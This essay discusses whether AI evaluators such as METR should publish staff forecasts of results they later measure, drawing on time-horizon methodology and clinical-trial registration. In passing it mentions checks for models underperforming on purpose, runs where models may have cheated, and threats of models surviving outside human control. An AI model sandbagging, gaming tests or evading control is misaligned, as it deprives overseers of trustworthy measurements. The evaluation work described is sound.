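# Should AI evaluation organizations publish their staff's forecasts of results they will later measure?

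## What evaluators measure and what a staff forecast is

An AI evaluator is an organization, separate from the company developing an AI model, that measures what the model can do or tends to do. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, is probably the best known. Epoch AI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also test models. Their staff follow new models closely and often have a view of what the next test will show. A staff forecast is a prediction, stated by an evaluator's staff, of a result that the same evaluator will later measure. Evaluators have to decide whether to write these forecasts down and whether to publish them.

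### What evaluators do, and for whom

Evaluators do some of their work before a model is public, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Other tests use publicly available models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

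*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI developers have committed to let measured capabilities decide which safety precautions a model needs. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have changed strategy with METR's chart of AI progress in mind, and both technology optimists and people worried about catastrophe cite it to support their views. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is a key reference in the International AI Safety Report, and would recommend it to an overworked policymaker who had time for only one indicator. The press treats updates to the chart as events, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that on some days seems to depend on a single graph. Investors also have an evident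 interest in these results, since the value of an AI company depends on what its next models will be able to do.

Other forecasters also use the results. The AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI might automate AI research, estimates when a developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median estimate for that date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR measurements.

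METR and Epoch AI have no power to license or forbid anything, so their results matter only as far as people believe them. Readers have to take much of the work on trust. Outsiders cannot rerun most of METR's tasks, which it keeps secret so that developers do not train models on them, deliberately or by accident. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check some of METR's other work. METR releases analysis code and data for its best-known measurement, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a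 different statistical model.

### The 50% time horizon

That measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts a model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in March 2025, and most of the forecasts relevant here are about it.

METR measures models on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes about three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies.

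To find those durations, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. When it has no usable attempt, it uses an estimate, as it does for most long tasks. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more (METR 2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how models then attempt the tasks. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. This is called elicitation, which means choosing tools, prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Staff then launch six independent runs on every task in a separate test set, about a thousand runs in all, and count each run as a success or a failure.

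Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* the model's chance of success, the formula of Kwa and colleagues amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of the two unknowns, *h* and β, that best match the observed successes. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, t/h is 1 and *p* is one half for any β, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

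In a toy example, an agent attempts five half-hour tasks and five eight-hour tasks, six times each, for 30 runs at each length. It succeeds in 24 of the short runs (80%) and 6 of the long ones (20%). The curve through both points has β = 1 and *h* = 2 hours, so the agent's horizon is two hours even though it attempted no two-hour tasks. At half an hour, t/h is 1/4 and *p* is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%; at eight hours, t/h is 4 and *p* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

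Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, because models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

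The margin of error on a measured horizon is wide. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note METR published that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Anyone who forecasts next year's horizon is therefore forecasting a reported number, which depends partly on noise and the choice of tasks. METR's staff know more than outsiders about the choice of tasks, which does change.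 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Five things that pass for "METR's forecast"

A trend projection is a future value read off a curve fitted to past results. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, and they extended that trend to project a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A person still has to choose which trend to extend, because the same paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for the models of 2024 alone. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the slower rate. The forecaster also has to choose a scale. Fithian found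 that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which makes a jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An individual employee's forecast adds that person's judgement to the measured trend, as in Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she set a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March, when she was working at METR, her guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That guess was her own and did not commit anyone else at METR. METR also makes this distinction in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which credits a model of AI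 timelines to "a METR researcher".

A poll of staff combines many such guesses, as when one METR employee informally asked about a dozen colleagues for theirs. The average depends on who answered, it can be a number few respondents would have chosen, and no one has to defend it.

An organization issues an official forecast under its own name. Staff who disagree have to settle on a wording, someone has to approve it, and the organization, rather than an individual employee, is responsible if the forecast is wrong. A reader who sees "METR" beside a figure may well assume it is an official forecast when it came from a poll or a personal post.

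People outside the evaluation organizations have also forecast these measurements. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public forecast the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. These look very cautious next to Cotra's January figure of 24 hours partly because hers is for the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. By that rough conversion, the experts' 3.4 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 17 hours, much closer to Cotra's figure.

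Of these, only the employee's forecast, the poll and the official forecast can be staff forecasts. A trend projection becomes part of a staff forecast when an employee adopts it as their own expectation.

### The choices open to an evaluator

An evaluator whose staff have expectations about a coming result can do one of five things with them.

- Record nothing. The expectations still exist, and people will talk about them over lunch, but afterwards no one can say reliably what they were.
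- Keep the forecast private. Staff write it down and score themselves later, which may improve their judgement. Outsiders learn nothing from it.
- Seal it. The evaluator fixes the forecast in a way that proves its date, for instance by depositing it with a third party, and discloses it only after the result is in.
- Publish it before the result. Everyone sees it, including the developer and the staff who will run the test.
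- Publish it with the result. Readers can compare the two at once. Unless the evaluator also sealed the forecast, they have to trust that it came first and that less flattering ones did not stay in a drawer.

An evaluator can move down this list later but not back up, because it can't make a published forecast private again.

The main reason to publish forecasts is that they show which results were surprising and let readers test the forecaster's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. That figure alone does not show whether informed people expected it, but Cotra's January forecast does. She had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, and within weeks she said that was much too low. Testing judgement matters because evaluators ask readers to rely on theirs. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several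 plausible readings, and that its own researchers were very unsure how to combine them. Readers cannot weigh that evidence themselves, but a record of past forecasts, including the misses, would give them at least some indirect evidence of how good the evaluators' judgement is.

The main reason against publishing is that a forecast may bias the measurement, or appear to. Measuring a time horizon requires judgment. Staff choose the scaffold and decide which failures are spurious and should be fixed. Human reviewers look at runs in which the model may have cheated and decide whether to re-score them. In the toy case above, if reviewers turned three of the six long successes into failures, the horizon would drop from two hours to just under an hour and a half. In some newer tests, the staff's judgments are the measurement. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers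 scored them and judged none useful. At any of these points, an employee who has published a forecast might push the result towards it without noticing. There is no evidence that Cotra's March post had this effect, but it gave a figure for the end of the year while, as she mentions, her colleagues were trying to build tasks hard enough to measure it. A critic who disliked the eventual result could cite that without proving bias.

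## Forecasts that evaluators have shared and withheld

Only a few forecasts by evaluators' staff are public, and most of them concern METR's time horizon. Individual employees made the ones that rest on personal judgement. When METR and Epoch AI have published forecasts as organizations, they have mostly extended a trend line.

### The poll of METR staff

In late 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, asked colleagues what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR was still reporting something like it. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They used Fatebook, a tool for recording predictions, and Jurkovic posted the averages in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. Jurkovic called the poll very rough and thought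 the respondents might expect slightly faster progress than the rest of the staff.

METR did not issue these numbers, and the comment does not present them as METR's position. The comment also leaves out the individual answers. An average of 29% could come from ten people who all said about 29%, or from three who were nearly certain and seven who thought the outcome was nearly impossible.

Jurkovic took the two averages to imply a median a bit above 20 hours; interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 22. Someone replied that this was far above trend. The poll can be dated to the last weeks of 2025 because people replying to it treated the 2 hours 42 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR published in November 2025, as the latest result, and were still waiting for the Claude Opus 4.5 figure, which was out by mid-January. Getting from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20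 hours by the end of 2026 takes nearly three doublings, or one about every four and a half months. A seven-month doubling time would have given about 10 hours by then, and a four-month one about 27, so the staff's forecasts were, on average, closer to the faster trend.

One reader also guessed at the reasons, suggesting that METR's coming results for newer models might explain a return to fast growth, or that METR might be adding much longer tasks. Nothing in the comment shows that respondents had seen unpublished results. But an evaluator that shares a forecast by insiders should expect people to read it as a hint about what the insiders already know.

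Jurkovic also asked how likely the question was to resolve unambiguously, and respondents put the chance at about 60% on average. It could resolve as ambiguous because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and might fail to make more. Combining the 60% with the first answer gives roughly a 41% chance that METR would report a horizon above 16 hours, a 19% chance of a shorter one, and a 40% chance that it would report nothing comparable.

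METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max helps explain the doubt. To estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best model tested on it. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR thought might be faulty. Both thresholds in the poll were higher. Anyone could extend the trend from public data, but only METR's staff knew how the work on longer tasks was going, so the 60% was probably the most informative number in the poll.

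A trader also pasted Jurkovic's comment under Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a play-money prediction market on the highest horizon METR reports for any model released by the end of August 2026. The trader described the comment as relevant to several such markets, and someone replied that a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad". This mattered to traders because the market's rules allow it to be cancelled if METR stops publishing comparable results. The trades shown beside the two comments were for only 50 and 5 units of play money, and there is no sign that the poll moved the odds.

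Jurkovic had polled METR's staff once before, while an intern there, about when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Jurkovic reported that more than half of METR's employees had a median date before the end of 2030. When someone asked whether that meant all employees or only those who had answered, Jurkovic said the method was not very robust and guessed that about 80% had medians before 2030. Other readers asked for the full distribution, or for a question about AI speeding up AI research, since people disagree about how hard remote jobs are. METR does not measure what share of remote jobs AI could automate, so its results will never settle whether these forecasts were right, and the poll provides little evidence about whether staff can predict their own measurements.

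### Ajeya Cotra, before and after joining METR

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 is probably the best-known prediction of a METR result. When she published it on January 14, 2026, she referred to METR's task builders as "they". Her revision, written the next month and published by early March, describes METR as the place "where I now work", so she seems to have joined between mid-January and early March. She had already been credited as a reviewer in METR's July 2025 paper on AI coding tools, but she was still an outsider when she made the 24-hour forecast. Only her later guess of more than 100 hours was a staff forecast.

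In January she also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so this forecast, unlike her time horizon forecast, simply extended the trend. Epoch AI calculates the index, so her move to METR did not make this a forecast of her own employer's results.

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon prompted the revision, but Cotra put little weight on the exact figure, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed by the model's results on the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person over eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found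 it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

Like Jurkovic's respondents, she was unsure that METR would be able to measure the result. She also doubted that the time horizon would remain meaningful for very long tasks, because most month-long projects can be split among several people. She reported that a METR colleague had suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

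Cotra also registered earlier predictions, for 2025, in a December 2024 survey run by Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% roughly a week after she answered. She underestimated leading AI companies' annualized revenue, predicting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She has therefore erred in both directions, which readers could not have learned from the January forecast alone. In August 2026 she also scored her more qualitative predictions for the year.

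METR also lets its staff speculate under their own names in *Notes*, a section of its website for rough research updates. In a February 2026 piece there, METR researcher Thomas Kwa uses a model with eight parameters to predict that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The piece is something between a personal post and an official forecast, since METR hosts it and warns readers about its status, but Kwa is responsible for the prediction.

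### What organizations have projected

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, told Patrick McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the organization is very interested in forecasting the next few months and years, and that this is easier with a steady trend to extrapolate.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report includes an official projection with a number and a date. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within about six months, either by greatly speeding up AI research or by surviving on their own outside human control. To answer this, it needed a horizon that real progress was unlikely to exceed, which it calculated in three steps.

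1. It resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each resample it extended the growth from that horizon, but moved the starting point back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before the release.
3. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one in forty of the projections exceeded.

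The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other reasonable methods of calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too short for either danger. These estimates are deliberately high and do not represent what METR expected. They also assume no breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

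METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It says confidential information it received later made it more confident in the 20-hour limit, but outsiders cannot check this.

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 does not test this projection, because the projection is about OpenAI and Anthropic makes Claude, and because the margin of error is huge. Still, it is uncomfortable that about two months early, a competitor's model came so close to the figure METR had calculated as a near-worst case.

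In the same report, METR predicted that for the next six months AI agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. METR had already built two of its example tasks, one involving a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and the other a text-based adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each. This prediction is narrower than a time horizon forecast and much easier to check, since someone can run the next model on the same two tasks.

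METR used its expectations as evidence, too. One reason it doubted that the model had underperformed on purpose was that the results roughly matched what it had expected. Readers can check part of this, because METR had published its seven-month and four-month trends in March 2025 and the new result fell between them. METR also wrote that the result matched its staff's qualitative impressions of the model, but there is no dated record of those impressions. An evaluator that treats agreement with expectations as a sign that a measurement is sound should be able to show what it expected beforehand.

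Epoch AI has made a projection for FrontierMath, a test that it owns and runs. Its report on what AI might look like in 2030 projected that models would reach 70% on the test in the first half of 2026. In October 2025 the best score on a single run was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined how much of that gap existing models could close.

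Epoch AI checked which problems any model had ever solved. GPT-5 solved 29% on one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, so more runs would not have helped much. Together, all the models solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI then estimated that endless reruns might add 7 percentage points from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (an OpenAI model with web search) and 6 from all the others, for a ceiling of about 70%. It concluded that the projection was believable, because new models could get most of the way to it just by becoming reliable on problems that some model had already solved.

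Epoch AI also wrote down in advance how it would interpret a score of 70%. It would see the gains as better reliability if they came from problems that models had solved before, and as a real advance in ability if many came from problems no model had solved. I think this is more useful than the projection itself, because people will be tempted to choose whichever interpretation they prefer once a high score is in.

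Researchers at Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, and MATS, a research training programme, have forecast results on tests that other organizations created. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). METR created RE-Bench and supplied the scores of eight models.

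They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score. Together these give

score = σ(e(c·date + d) + f)

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are numbers estimated from past models. When they tested the method on older models and benchmarks, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. One of the five alternatives did slightly better, at 8.2, but it needed benchmark scores that were not always available for the newest models.

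| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong reference solution. The gap between the columns comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones, so a forecast of "the SWE-bench score" would mean little without the setup. Pimpale and colleagues were careful to specify it, though in one place their paper gives 55% and 85% instead of 54% and 87%. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method didn't account for recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering.

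Checking the 54% forecast requires running the same simple setup on models from early 2026. The code is public, so either Apollo or outsiders could do this. Checking the 87% forecast depends on scores that other people post to a public leaderboard. These are an evaluator's forecasts, but the evaluator itself might measure only some of the results.

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is known to have published a similar forecast. Their staff may not make any, may keep them private, or may have published some that attracted no attention. The lack of known forecasts therefore doesn't imply a policy of withholding them.

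### The coding trial and the forecast it lacked

METR has published other people's forecasts next to one of its own results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. The tasks were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use. The researchers asked the developers, as well as 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, to forecast how much AI would change the time the tasks took.

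| Group | Average forecast | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less time | 80% less to 82% more |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less time | 89% less to no change |
| Developers | 24% less time | — |
| **Measured result** | **19% more time** | |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. Without the forecasts, people could have claimed afterwards that the result was obvious. At the end of the study, the developers had not noticed the slowdown and estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

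The experts had a fair chance of forecasting accurately. METR gave them a description of the design, a list of the projects and figures on the developers' experience with AI tools. It also told them that the study was still under way, so METR did not yet know the result either. METR told them that 25% of the developers had used the main coding tool before, but the true share was 44%. If anything, that error should have made the experts more cautious about AI's benefits. METR also offered most of them up to $50, and about a third of them up to $100, paying less the further their forecasts were from the result.

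The developers' forecasts improved the measurement itself. Before the random draw, each developer estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. They were badly wrong about the effect of AI but fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Becker and colleagues used the estimates to correct for difficulty, with the equation

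log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1. In the raw averages, tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer, but by the developers' estimates those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The correction is valid because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

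The comparison does not include forecasts from METR's own staff. METR could have collected them when it collected the experts' forecasts, with almost no extra effort. Staff running the study could see some of the data as it came in, which could have influenced their forecasts, but collecting the forecasts before the first task would have avoided this. It is not clear whether anyone at METR wrote down a numerical forecast.

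In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) called the finding surprising and wrote that many of its researchers thought AI systems were already impressive and advancing quickly. The result was also in some tension with METR's time horizon work. "Surprising" could mean that staff had expected AI to save 5% of the developers' time or 40%, and readers would assess their judgement very differently in each case.

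These views influenced the title of the main chart. METR considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which had stronger statistical support because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from all the forecasts. Staff also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. METR put the slowdown in the title because it was a real effect that the study had measured. It explained that playing the slowdown down would have relied on the staff's picture of AI being right, and admitted that they are "often surely" wrong. METR's account is unusually frank about how an evaluator's expectations can affect what it tells the public. If METR had also published a dated staff forecast, readers could have seen how far the title went against what its staff had believed.

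METR's next study shows why this might matter more in future. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) then reported that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR thinks these refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is, which is sensible because the developers who refuse are likely to be those who gain most from it. But this interpretation also moves the result in the direction that staff impressed by AI would have expected, and readers have no earlier forecast from those staff to compare it with.

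## What clinical-trial registration commits researchers to

Clinical-trial registration is the obvious precedent for recording something before a result is known. Investigators describe a trial in a public registry before it starts, and anyone can later compare the description with the published paper. The description covers what the investigators will do, but no rule requires them to predict the results.

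### What investigators register

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, states who may take part, which treatments the investigators will compare and how many participants they plan to enroll. It also names the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the trial succeeded. Most of the detail about the analysis is in two longer documents, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. US rules require the sponsors of many trials to post these, but only when they post the results.

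Naming the primary outcome beforehand matters because investigators usually measure many outcomes. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference on any one of them. Across ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so investigators who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results will often find something to report. Choosing it beforehand keeps the chance of a false positive on that outcome at 5%.

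Registration was largely voluntary until medical journals made it a condition of publication. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would reject trials starting from July 2005 unless the investigators had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase and to post results, generally within a year of finishing the main data collection.

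An evaluator measuring a time horizon has similar things to settle.

| Fixed for a trial | Equivalent for a time horizon |
|---|---|
| Who may take part | Model version, scaffold, tools and computing budget |
| Primary outcome | 50% or 80% horizon, and the version of the task suite |
| Number of participants | Number of tasks, and of runs on each |
| Analysis | The curve to fit, and the rules for re-scoring runs in which the model may have cheated |

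METR already settles several of these choices by applying one published method to successive models. The choices its staff still make each time, such as which failures count as spurious, are riskier.

### Evidence that registration matters

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

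The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration contributed to the drop in successes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials used tougher comparisons, but about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo.

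Still, registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop, including a shortage of effective new heart drugs. ClinicalTrials.gov also opened only in 2000, and by Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then. Because these trials were registered well after they began, registration can't have shaped their design, though it may have limited what investigators could report. A success rate of 8% is low even for big trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome, so something else probably lowered the heart trials' success rate.

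Registration also depends on someone checking published results against the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals in *COMPare* (2019). On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes each without declaring them. The team found enough discrepancies in 58 of the trials to send the journals a correction letter for each, and the journals published 23 of the letters. An evaluator could likewise depart from its registered plan unnoticed unless an outsider compared the plan with what it reported.

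### The forecast inside the sample size

An expectation does enter a trial's plan when investigators decide how many patients they need, because small effects take more patients to detect. For a trial that compares death rates, the usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate under standard care and p₂ the assumed rate under the new treatment. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the assumed effect if it is real.

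Suppose 30% of patients die under standard care and the investigators assume the treatment will cut this to 20%. The trial then needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290, patients per group. If the treatment actually cuts the death rate only to 28.6%, the same formula gives about 16,600 per group, and a trial with 290 per group has roughly a 6% chance of finding a significant benefit.

*Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) compared assumed and observed effects in trials that tried to reduce deaths among critically ill adults. Investigators had assumed an average reduction in mortality of 10.1 percentage points, but the average observed reduction was 1.4 points.

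Investigators don't always expect the effect they assume, so this may not be plain over-optimism. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (2018), by Cook, Julious and colleagues, lets investigators choose a difference because it would be important to patients or doctors, as well as because it is realistic. Investigators may also work backwards from the number of patients they can recruit. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), by Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, points out that someone who knows they can recruit only 600 patients may assume an effect that 600 patients could reveal.

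Evaluators make a comparable assumption when they decide how long their hardest tasks should be. Staff in Jurkovic's poll expected a horizon by the end of 2026 that was already too long for METR's late-2025 suite to measure. With each new suite, an evaluator could state the range of results the suite is meant to measure and how long staff expect it to last. This would tell readers something about staff expectations while disclosing only an assumption the evaluator had to make anyway.

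### How well investigators forecast their own studies

Benjamin and colleagues also emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials to ask for the probabilities of a significant result in favor of the treatment, full recruitment and completion on time. Only 740 replied. By June 2019, the main result was available for 104 of their trials, and more could be scored on recruitment and timing.

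| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The investigators did no better than that when forecasting their main result, and did much worse on recruitment and timing, which one might expect them to know most about.

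The investigators' forecasts still helped distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. A reader who knew how much optimism to subtract could have made good use of these forecasts. But each investigator made only one forecast, so no one could know how much to subtract for a particular person. AI evaluators test new models several times a year, so their staff could build up individual track records.

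The optimism also appears when people judge others' work. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found it among 138 experts who forecast whether other laboratories could repeat published cancer experiments. The study covered few experiments, and all had the same outcome, so it could not test whether the experts could distinguish experiments that would replicate from those that would not.

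DellaVigna and Linos found better forecasters in nudge units, teams that test small changes to government letters, forms and websites. *RCTs to Scale* (2022) covers 126 trials with 23 million participants, including every trial by two of the largest US units. The changes raised take-up of what the government offered by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges reported in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the units' average result. Most guessed too high, but the nudge practitioners came very close.

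This is probably because practitioners had seen the failures. Academics learn about nudges mainly from published trials, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 to selective publication, which small samples made worse. METR's staff also see everything, including runs and models that never make the news, so their forecasts may be more like the nudge practitioners' than the doctors'. But the practitioners were right about an average over many trials, which is much easier to predict than a single result.

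DellaVigna also helped found the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of studies before their results are known. A research team posts a description of its experiment and some questions about the outcome. Academics, practitioners and others answer, and the team later compares their answers with the results. METR did much the same for its coding trial. The platform's founders hoped it would help people recognize surprising results, and that journals would be more willing to publish a finding of no effect if experts had predicted a large one.

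DellaVigna and Vivalt later analyzed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be large. People who knew the field well were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An evaluator would therefore be unwise to give extra weight to the most confident colleague's forecast.

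### Would a confident forecast make the test improper?

The medical norm of equipoise seems to count against publishing forecasts. It holds that doctors should randomly assign patients to treatments only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, since otherwise they would knowingly give some patients the worse one. An investigator who announces a 95% chance of success might therefore appear unjustified in running the trial.

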